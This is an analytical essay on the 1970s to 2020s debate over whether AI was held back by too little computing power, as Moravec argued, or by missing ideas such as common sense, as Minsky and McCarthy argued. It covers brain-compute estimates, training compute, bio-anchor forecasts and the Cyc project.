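# Moravec versus Minsky on whether AI lacked computing power or ideas

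## What Moravec and Minsky each claimed

Artificial intelligence (AI) research began in the 1950s with high hopes, but by the mid-1970s its progress had disappointed many people in the field. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford University, began arguing in 1976 that researchers' computers were about a million times too weak for the job. Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, thought that the hardware was good enough but that researchers did not yet know how to give a program common sense. People now have a similar disagreement about whether AI's gains come from scale or from better methods.

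### The field in the mid-1970s

Moravec was a robot builder. He made his first robot at ten, out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, and earned his doctorate in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that a large computer steered through obstacle courses, according to John Brockman's introduction to Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). Minsky, a generation older, was a mathematician by training. He had built an electronic learning machine in 1951 and directed MIT's AI Laboratory until 1973.

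AI had some successes by then. In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) listed a system from MIT that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most experienced people, and a chess program that had just won the Minnesota Open. Other programs could follow spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, or tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. But according to a 2001 account in *American Heritage*, nobody could come close to making a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does.

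Most of this work ran on one model of computer, the PDP-10, which cost about half a million dollars when new. It carried out roughly a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. Moravec used MIPS to measure speed in his later work and rated the PDP-10 at just under 1. The researchers in a laboratory shared the machine, which reduced the compute, or amount of calculation, available to each program. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that sharing left each user with about a tenth of the machine's power. Writing in a convenient programming language instead of the machine's own code reduced this by another factor of ten, and some languages left the user with a thousandth of the original power.

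### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec began that essay, which he finished in May 1976, by arguing that intelligence evolved more than once, in lineages that separated very early. Vertebrates and mollusks both descend from something like a hydra, an animal with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses and squid developed large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates, and the octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, retreats to its lair, and after several more tries grips both bowl and cork and pulls. Birds are closer to humans, with whom they share a reptile ancestor from 300 million years ago. By Moravec's account, most birds beat all mammals except the higher primates at certain kinds of learning, using brain regions that mammals do not have.

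Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be so hard to build. If evolution had found it several times by trial and error, under tight biological constraints, then engineers should be able to find it too. He also thought that every animal he placed near human intelligence had about a hundred billion neurons, though their nervous systems differed in design. His conclusion about engineering is less secure than his zoology because, by his own account, the lineages inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so evolution did not solve the whole problem afresh each time.

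Considering size led Moravec to compare a PDP-10 with the human visual system and with the whole brain, and he estimated that the computer was about a million times less powerful than it needed to be. He called closing that gap "human equivalence", meaning computing power equal to that of a human brain, whatever program runs on it. A machine could therefore reach human equivalence and do nothing intelligent. His estimate also covers only running compute, the calculation a finished system needs in order to operate. In 1976 he did not estimate training compute, the calculation that goes into making a system learn beforehand.

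Moravec expected the gap to close fast. At the time, a million dollars would buy a thousand small machines in bulk, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that. By about 1986, a million dollars would then buy the computing power of a million such machines, enough for human equivalence. Much of the rest of the essay is a design for connecting and programming that many processors.

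The more contentious part of his case was about how the shortage affected research. Brute force means solving a problem by trying or calculating many possibilities instead of finding a shortcut. Minsky gave an example in a 1990 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. People find it very hard to fit a set of five-square puzzle pieces into a rectangle, but a programmer at MIT had a computer try every arrangement, which took a couple of minutes. This approach fails on larger problems. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so there are about a thousand sequences of two moves, a million of four and a billion of six.

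Moravec believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only weak machines kept people from using them. In his view, researchers instead spent their time looking for efficient methods, "even where there is no evidence that they exist." Finding such methods is now usually called algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result with less compute. Moravec considered this search honorable science but a slow way to get the job done. He argued that with more compute, people could run competing schemes to see which worked, and that the resulting programs, even if clumsy, would help build better ones.

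Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. He argued that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and attempts at human-powered flight. With enough power, he said, even a shingle will fly, and designers can then work out the finer points of lift and turbulence on bad airplanes that at least leave the ground. He accepted the need for theory but thought it would come sooner once something worked. The comparison assumes what he needed to show, that AI in 1976 lacked computing power rather than ideas.

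In a closing section headed "Bombast," Moravec explained why he thought so few colleagues agreed with him. In AI's early days, he wrote, many people suspected that their machines were much too small but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, yet the results were still "embarrassingly sparse." People then stopped raising the subject, partly because they saw no solution and partly because they feared that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. Moravec also accused many of the field's most influential figures, whom he did not name, of snobbery. He said they wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, where they would first find the laws of intelligence and then build the machines easily, and they disdained the suggestion that the problems were ones of engineering, scale and complexity.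 He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything.

Moravec's own history complicates his argument. Tenfold gains every five years for two decades make a ten-thousandfold improvement, and sparse results after that much growth would also be expected if AI lacked ideas. Moravec has to rely on the size of the remaining gap. If machines were still a million times too weak, the earlier gains might not have been enough to produce visible results.

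Moravec argued for decades that AI lacked computing power. In the 1977 essay and in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in July 1976 and revised in 1978, he estimated the shortfall at a factor of between a hundred thousand and a million. He now linked it to the functions "for which humans are specially wired," such as seeing and hearing. He also complained that AI laboratories were using weaker computers than they had to, since the largest scientific machines ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, at a price of around ten million dollars. His book *Mind Children* (1988) brought the argument to a wider audience. In a 1998 paper, republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that AI programs improve as researchers get faster hardware, and he expected cheap machines to have human-level power in the 2020s.

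In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec described the view of some AI practitioners that the hardware is sufficient and that unsolved conceptual problems stand in the way. He allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing," because eyes and ears deliver more raw data than computers could handle. He also conceded that existing computers might be able to run a humanlike intelligence if someone wrote it in a sufficiently abstract way, though finding such a program might take lifetimes of work by geniuses or be beyond people altogether. On this view, compute and ingenuity can substitute for each other up to a point, and Moravec was betting that compute would be easier to get.

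### McCarthy's reply

The surviving written reply to the 1976 essay came from John McCarthy, who had founded the AI group at MIT with Minsky and had led Stanford's AI laboratory since 1963. Moravec had thanked him in the essay's acknowledgments. Within weeks, McCarthy (1976) wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that he generally doubted the essay's conclusions.

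McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He also said that the computers of the day, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

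These statements are consistent. McCarthy denied that more compute was strictly necessary or would be enough by itself, but he left open whether it would save time, which was a large part of what Moravec cared about. He rejected the premise that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, calling it "simply false." If such a method existed for vision, he reasoned, Moravec should already be able to demonstrate it by letting a slow machine run for longer. This is a serious objection, because even a slow machine would eventually produce an answer if someone knew how to write the program.

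He also found part of Moravec's argument from animals unconvincing. He pointed out that animals' mental machinery had to evolve, and that engineers can use some designs that evolution could not produce. This limits what we can learn from animals about how a machine has to work, but it does less to weaken Moravec's broader point that intelligence can be built at all.

### Minsky on hardware

Moravec and Minsky had no comparable exchange. They stated their contrasting positions separately, often years apart, and Moravec did not identify Minsky as one of the practitioners he criticized in his 2000 essay.

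A lack of hardware limited Minsky's early work on neural networks. His 1951 machine, which had some 300 vacuum tubes and about 40 artificial neurons, learned to find its way through simulated mazes. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, for a 1981 profile in *The New Yorker*, that he had once hoped a big enough network might get lucky and learn to imagine things. He later decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, more than he could afford to build. He gave up on large networks without having tried one, so his remark leaves open whether scale would have been enough.

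By 1990 Minsky saw a different problem. In the interview with WGBH he focused on representation, the form in which a program stores knowledge, such as logical sentences, a network of linked concepts or the weights of a neural network. Successful programs each used one representation, but he believed that ordinary thinking needs six or ten, along with some way of managing the relations between them. "I don't think that's a very hard problem," he said, but for some reason no one was working on it. He also thought that size mattered, at least in animals, remarking in the same interview that a creature needs a billion brain cells to be intelligent.

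Minsky made his most direct statement about computers two years later, in *Future of AI Technology* (1992), an article for the Japanese journal *Toshiba Review*. He wrote that modern hardware was so fast and reliable that "we can employ almost any programs we can create." He thought a lack of commonsense knowledge held AI back, meaning the everyday facts any child knows, such as that a string can pull but not push.

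In his sentence about hardware, Minsky claimed only that the programs people could write in 1992 would run on the computers of 1992. This is weaker than claiming that those computers could be as intelligent as people if someone found the right program. Nor was he judging the PDP-10, since sixteen years of improvement at the rate Moravec cited would have made computers more than a thousand times faster. Moravec could have accepted Minsky's claim without giving up his own thesis. He had argued that weak machines steer researchers toward methods that need little computation, and researchers who have adapted in that way will find that their programs fit their machines.

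Two other remarks by Minsky suggest the same view, though neither mentions computing power. In his introduction to the 1997 collection *HAL's Legacy*, David Stork summarized Minsky's chapter as a complaint that researchers had moved on too early to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition, leaving the central work on learning, reasoning and creativity undone. Minsky told PBS, for *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that he did not think an intelligent machine was "so hard" to build. He said one should look for 20 or 30 ways of solving different kinds of problems, and for a higher-level part that chooses among them.

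We can therefore confidently attribute the stronger claim, that existing computers could match people, to McCarthy but not to Minsky. Attributing it to Minsky would require a dated quotation, and there is none among the remarks above. The obvious places to look for one are Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI and Minsky's talk at the 2001 Game Developers Conference, "It's 2001. Where Is HAL?"

By the 1990s, Moravec's jibe about theoretical physics did not fit Minsky well either. Minsky ended his 1992 article by writing that physicists could reasonably hope for a simple and elegant "theory of everything," but that AI had to deal with a much larger "everything" and could not always expect to simplify and unify its knowledge. He advised his colleagues to stop envying the physicists and learn how to combine many theories that do not unify. Moravec wanted more experiments on bigger machines and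 Minsky wanted more work on how to combine different methods, but by then neither expected to find a short list of laws for AI.

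## Estimates from the brain of how much computing power is needed

Moravec's claim that computers were about a million times too weak came from comparing them with the brain. He published estimates of the brain's computing power in 1976, 1988 and 1998, each about ten times the previous one. A millionfold shortfall could explain why programs of the 1970s did so little, even if researchers had the right ideas.

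### The 1976 estimates

Moravec began with sight because biologists had studied the nerve layers near the retina in some detail. These layers perform simple operations on an image, such as detecting edges or movement. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. Moravec assumed that the cortex does as much computing for its thickness as the retina does, so it could apply a thousand operations to each image. The optic nerve has a million fibers, so he treated an image as a million pixels, and the eye handles about ten images a second. The visual system would then apply 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second.

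He compared this with a typical step in computer vision, which subtracts from each pixel the average of the pixels around it. On a PDP-10, even tightly written code took at least 10 seconds to do this to a 256 by 256 pixel picture, so a million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds. The visual system does 10,000 such operations per second, which makes the PDP-10 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this figure to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

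His second estimate covered the whole brain and used a measure from information theory. He counted the states that a system can reach in one step, expressed that number in bits, and divided by the time the step takes. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not, and that each can change about once a millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 instruction takes about a microsecond and selects among 32 operations, 16 registers and 262,144 memory locations, which amounts to 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. Because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, Moravec lowered the figure to at most about 10 million. The brain's rate is about four million times higher, which he rounded to a million.

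Moravec counted every neuron in the brain that could switch, but only the distinct results of the computer's instructions. He acknowledged this difference, and calculated that a processor with 100,000 components, each switching in a ten-millionth of a second, could reach a trillion bits per second if someone rewired it for each new task. That would cut the brain's lead from a factor of a million to 40. Rewiring would take too much design work to be practical, so the larger figure fairly describes what researchers could use. But much of the million-fold gap comes from making the computer easy to reprogram.

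Moravec's forecast that a million dollars would buy a million PDP-10s' worth of computing by 1986 was too optimistic. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the most powerful supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about six million dollars and exceeded 10 million MIPS. The price of a million MIPS therefore fell below a million dollars between 1998 and 2004, at least a decade later than he had forecast.

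### The retina as a yardstick

By 1998 Moravec had a more direct way to estimate the computing power of nerve tissue. Each of the million fibers in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one of these, so a full image takes 100 million instructions. Repeating this ten times a second requires 1,000 MIPS, which Moravec took as the power of the retina. The human brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach this before 2030.

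This is over a hundred times the 1976 figure of a million PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS each. The estimate in *Mind Children* (1988) lies between the two, at 10 trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. Moravec later explained that he had also started from 1,000 MIPS for the retina in the book, but had scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

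Moravec's hardware forecasts from these years were more accurate than his 1976 forecast. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 million MIPS before 2010, and the Virginia Tech cluster did so years early. The 1998 forecast also looks reasonable for speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, listed the V100, a processor used for AI, at about $10,000 for 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. If one operation counts as one instruction, that equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS, at ten times his target price and with a decade left in the forecast period. If prices then fell tenfold in five years, the rate Moravec had used in 1976, the same speed would cost about $1,000 by 2025 or 2026. The forecast looks less accurate for memory, because Moravec also estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes,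 far more than a home computer's working memory holds.

### McCarthy's slow computer

McCarthy relied on Moravec's own 1976 estimate when he challenged Moravec to demonstrate brute-force vision on a slow machine. If the visual system applies a thousand operations to each picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours. Moravec's discount for skipping unnecessary operations strengthens McCarthy's objection by cutting the PDP-10's time to about three hours.

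In the 1978 version of his essay, Moravec in effect answered McCarthy, though he did not present it as a reply. He was writing a program to steer a camera-equipped vehicle around obstacles, and it needed several minutes of computing for each frame. He often could not tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of frames, which took hours. Some of his best ideas would have slowed the program by a further factor of 10 or 100. For example, he was almost certain that the vehicle would do better if it took pictures more often than every two feet. This needed very little extra programming, but a typical run would have taken days or weeks. Twenty years later, Moravec wrote that "research careers are too short" for vision experiments much more elaborate than those people had already run.

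Nobody could develop a vision program by trial and error if each picture took two days, which is McCarthy's own figure. A test on 30 pictures would take about two months, and 200 such tests would take more than 30 years.

But this does not support the claim that brute-force solutions were already known, since one slow run would be enough to show that a method worked. Moravec's experience supports the weaker claim that researchers need fast machines to find the right program as well as to run it. On this view, McCarthy was right that AI lacked ideas in 1976, and it lacked them partly because testing an idea took so long.

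### Other ways of counting

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned whether the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. The retina is thin, regular and highly optimized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons. He put the brain at 100 billion to a trillion neurons and the retina at 100 million, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, rather than Moravec's 100,000 times. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small.

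That correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by a smaller number gives a smaller answer, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec did not mention the mistake in his reply. He defended the use of volume, arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, so it should maximize the computing done by a given volume of tissue, not by each cell. He thought the retina might be atypical in either direction. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed the retina with unusual computing power, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and evolution may have found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where that constraint doesn't apply.

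Sandberg's separate estimate is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 100 trillion links. He then assumed that each link carries 100 signals a second and that each signal takes one instruction to handle. Moravec answered that counting signals was not very useful, because what matters is the final result, "not the fuss in doing it." The reply is reasonable, but it also undercuts his own second estimate from 1976, which counted how often neurons could switch.

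Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reached a still higher figure, which he treated as an upper bound, by counting the connections between individual neurons. He estimated 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carrying about 100 signals a second at 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 100 billion MIPS. Moravec's figure is a thousand times lower because it allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this is too few to simulate a neuron, but he assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together.

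Bostrom noticed a difficulty with this assumption. To replace a group of neurons with a shortcut, programmers have to know what the group does, and they may not find out until they have already built a working artificial brain without such shortcuts. The amount of compute needed therefore depends on how well people understand the brain. With little understanding, they might need Bostrom's figure, but a good deal more understanding might reduce it to Moravec's.

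The most thorough later estimate is Carlsmith's, made for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, and found a range of 10 million to 100 billion MIPS plausible. He thought 1 billion MIPS would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because researchers disagree about how much computing power is needed to reproduce the retina itself. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers than Moravec's.

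The table converts the estimates to MIPS, counting one operation as one instruction.

| Estimate | Method | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons that can switch | About 1 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 million |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Retina, scaled by neurons (corrected) | 1 million to 10 million |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns | 10 billion |
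| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals between neurons (upper bound) | 100 billion |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly modeling the brain's mechanisms | 10 million to 100 billion |

The highest figures are a hundred thousand times the lowest, so there is little reason to be confident in any of them as a target. But even the lowest is about a million times the power of a PDP-10. The later estimates therefore support Moravec on the narrow question of whether the computers of 1976 had much less power than a brain.

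### Running compute and training compute

All these figures are for the computing power needed to run a system. Training it can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10 billion operations to classify one image but took about a billion times as many to train.

Moravec expected something like this. In the 1998 paper he suggested that manufacturers would train robots on large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results into many robots. He did not estimate how much training a humanlike robot would need, but his figure for the brain allows a rough comparison. At 100 trillion operations per second, a human brain performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years. A factory computer with 1,000 times that power could do as many in 11 days.

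GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, also took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). That is about as much compute as a person uses by the age of 30, yet its abilities were well short of an adult's. Alexander also reports that the compute available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate would bring a leading model in 2026 to about 2 × 10^26 operations, about 2,000 times the human figure. Moravec's factory computer would need about 60 years to perform that many operations. He was right that training an AI would need a much bigger machine than running it, but his allowance of 1,000 times now looks too small.

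Machines may need so much more computation than a child because evolution has already shaped the child's brain, so counting from birth leaves out most of the computation. Another possibility is that people learn more efficiently than current training methods do, in which case AI is still missing something important about learning. Moravec observed in 1998 that the human genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so much of the brain's detail has to come from experience. This counts somewhat against the first explanation. But a few billion bits could still hold a very good method for learning, and comparing the totals cannot settle which explanation is right.

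### Yudkowsky's objection

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power might not be enough to predict when AI will match people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a longtime writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he imagined a conversation between himself and Moravec in 1988. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two, and an error in either is enough to ruin the forecast.

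Yudkowsky compared predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. Yudkowsky was confident that a designer who understood intelligence could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses.

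Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec answers that evolution works blindly, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution needed, they should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

Several people defended the real Moravec in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that *Mind Children* gave 2010 only as the date by which a supercomputer would have enough power. Christiano's reading was that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that Moravec, in his 1998 work, treated hardware as a precondition, after which researchers would still need time to develop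 the programs.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the method itself. He argued that AI progress depends on compute, human effort and time, and that compute has grown far more than the number of researchers. He concluded that forecasters should give compute the most attention, though not all of it. Moravec had taken a similar position in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson pressed him. He called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

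Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which drew on her colleague Carlsmith's estimates to forecast when people could afford to train an AI with broadly human abilities. Its central forecast was the 2050s. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that this looked about twenty years too late. He thought Cotra's biggest mistake was expecting algorithmic progress to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%, and he did not blame the brain figures. A later version of the model, with updated numbers, gives a date of 2030.

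Alexander took this as a partial vindication of the method, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a good forecast. This also supports Yudkowsky, because the number that caused the most error measured the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody knew how to graph. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological estimates with his own.

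Arithmetic shows most clearly why the brain's computing power is a poor guide to the minimum a program needs. Moravec estimated that people do general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, though he put their brains at 100 million MIPS. A PDP-10, with about a hundred-millionth of a brain's power, could outcalculate anyone. The difference was smaller in chess, where by his estimate Deep Blue matched the world champion with a thirtieth of a brain's power. An estimate from the brain measures how much power one evolved design uses, and people discover how much less is enough only when someone writes a better program. Moravec could show that the PDP-10 was far weaker than the brain, the only kind of machine known to have common sense, but he could not show that McCarthy was wrong to think a good enough program could make up the difference.

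## What programs failed to do, and the case for missing ideas

If a better program could make up for a weak computer, the failures of existing programs might show what a better one would need. Minsky argued this way for decades. He thought programs failed because they lacked common sense, and he had definite ideas about what it would take to give it to them.

### The string and the chess program

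In his 1992 article, Minsky asked readers to think about the word "string." Any child knows that you can tie up a package with string but can't eat string, and that you can pull something with it but not push. No computer knew any of this, and he thought the same was true of ten thousand other common words. He was still using the example in 2011, when he explained in Web of Stories' *Why can't machines do things that babies can?* that a taut string can't get any longer, so the object at the other end has to follow, whereas a string you push curls up.

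Minsky also noticed that programs could not do each other's tasks. Some played chess and others read printed characters, but none could do both, and no one had a good idea of how to combine them.

Minsky thought expert skills were easier to program than children's skills because they need fewer kinds of knowledge. In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the early programs for logic and calculus each contained no more than a hundred or so facts, most of them alike, and still solved college-level problems. A child building a house of blocks, by contrast, has to know about shapes, colors, space, time, support and balance, and keep track of what she is doing.

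Moravec could explain the same pattern by a lack of computing power. By his estimates, people use very little of their brainpower for calculation and a great deal for seeing and moving, so a weak computer should do well at calculus and badly with blocks. The chess program supports Minsky better, because no increase in speed would have enabled it to read.

### What Minsky thought was missing

Minsky wanted, first, a very large store of everyday knowledge. In 1998 he told *The New York Times* that common sense means knowing "maybe 30 or 50 million things about the world," in an interview later excerpted on the website Afflictor. He explained a similar figure in *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006). A person might know about a million things in each important area of life, such as language or other people. It is easy to think of a dozen such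 areas but hard to think of a hundred, so a few dozen million items might be enough.

He supported this with work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who concluded in 1986 that none of his subjects could learn more than about two bits per second over any long period. A lifetime of learning at that rate comes to about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, 100 million megabytes, is 200,000 times larger. Computers of the 1990s had plenty of storage for the smaller amount but far too little for the larger. But Landauer's figure may not cover everything a brain stores. Minsky had an imaginary student object that sensory and motor skills might depend on much more information, and he admitted that nobody had a good way to measure it.

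A program would also have to know what things are for. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) gave the example of two armchairs with the same shape. They are equally good for sitting in, but if one is heavier or more fragile, they may be very different for other purposes. A program that groups them by shape will miss this difference.

Finally, he wanted several representations in one system, so that a program could switch to another when one failed. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) illustrates this with the number three. You can recognize three things by counting them aloud or by matching them one to one with a standard set of three. Neither method is the real meaning of "three," and a person who knows both is harder to confuse.

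This view came partly from Minsky's attempt in the 1960s, with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, to build a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines* that one researcher had the program look for the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decoration. Another tried to find surfaces by their texture and shading, which worked some of the time. Combining methods made the robot more robust, but Minsky conceded that neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable. Moravec, who spent years waiting for slow vision programs to finish, would probably have blamed a lack of computing power.

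Minsky also proposed a way to choose among methods, which he set out most fully in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000). For any problem, he asked how many causes are at work and how large an effect each one has. For example, when you lie on a soft bed, millions of tiny fibers hold you up, and you wouldn't notice if one disappeared, but you would certainly notice if the bed lost one of its four legs.

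| | Few causes | Many causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Small effects** | Easy: try every possibility or recall the answer | Statistics and neural networks |
| **Large effects** | Logic | Usually intractable, unless a better representation simplifies the problem |

Most everyday problems lie between these corners. For these, Minsky recommended reasoning by analogy or using rules of thumb to search for a solution. He did not expect one theory to cover the whole table, and in 1990 he advised AI researchers to take their cue from biology instead of physics.

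In 1990 Minsky also wrote that neural networks had needed more computation and memory than the 1960s could provide, and that faster computers had since made them promising for some of the abilities of lower animals. This is Moravec's argument, applied to a method that Minsky thought insufficient by itself. In *Smart Machines* he went further than he had in his 1992 article. He wrote that psychologists such as Freud and Piaget had proposed rich theories of the mind that nobody could test, and that now "our computers are powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds," if someone could describe them clearly enough to program. So by the mid-1990s Minsky held something like the strong view that McCarthy had stated in 1976, although Minsky was talking about much faster machines.

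### Cyc

The main practical test of Minsky's diagnosis was Cyc, a store of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff began writing by hand in 1984. In Sabbatini's *Interview with Marvin Minsky*, Minsky called it the best system based on common sense. Its contents included the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half of a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half of a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

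To find such facts, Lenat's staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head belongs to the horse. If you change "head" to "roof," they know that the roof belongs to the barn. A staff member would record that horses have heads and barns do not, generalize this to a rule such as "animals have heads," and write the rule in a logical language. Cyc could then combine the rules to answer questions nobody had prepared it for, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had.

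Cyc's history supports Minsky on representation. Lenat's team at first assumed that one logical language, about as expressive as English, would be enough, but later called this assumption a trap. A general-purpose program for reasoning in that language was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries timed out, and Lenat turned it off. The team instead stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote over 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, including one that only balances chemical equations. More computing power would have helped the general-purpose program, but Lenat and Marcus doubted that a fast version was possible.

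By 2023 people had spent about 2,000 person-years writing Cyc's statements by hand. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million statements and $200 million. Lenat had expected Cyc to begin learning by itself after enough of this work, first by reading and later by running experiments. In a 2006 talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said that it could already take over more and more of the work of adding knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use. Liu concludes that the breakthrough never came and that the project failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, takes a kinder view in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, arguing that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it.

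Cyc therefore reached the lower end of Minsky's range of 30 to 50 million items and used many representations, but it did not acquire anything like a child's common sense. Minsky had written in 2000 that logic handles everyday stories badly because it splits knowledge into small, separate statements. He told Discover magazine that people instead search perhaps 50 million remembered anecdotes for the five or ten most relevant to their situation, and that hardly anyone was working on this. Cyc was a fair test of whether a big store of facts is enough, but a weaker test of Minsky's ideas about how to use one. Minsky could have said this in his defense, but it leaves his full proposal without a working example.

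### Moravec's reply

Moravec did not expect Cyc to succeed. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that it would capture broad verbal knowledge but still lack any understanding of sights, sounds and touch. He compared conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool. A clerk adding up figures has to ignore the feel of the chair, the noise down the hall and most of what the rest of the brain is doing. A computer adds better than the clerk because it has nothing to ignore. On this view, early AI programs reproduced conscious reasoning but not the mental activity beneath it.

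Moravec accepted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but not for sensing, because a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret even a small part of what eyes and ears take in. More knowledge doesn't remove that burden, since knowing more facts about string does not reduce the amount of data in a picture of string.

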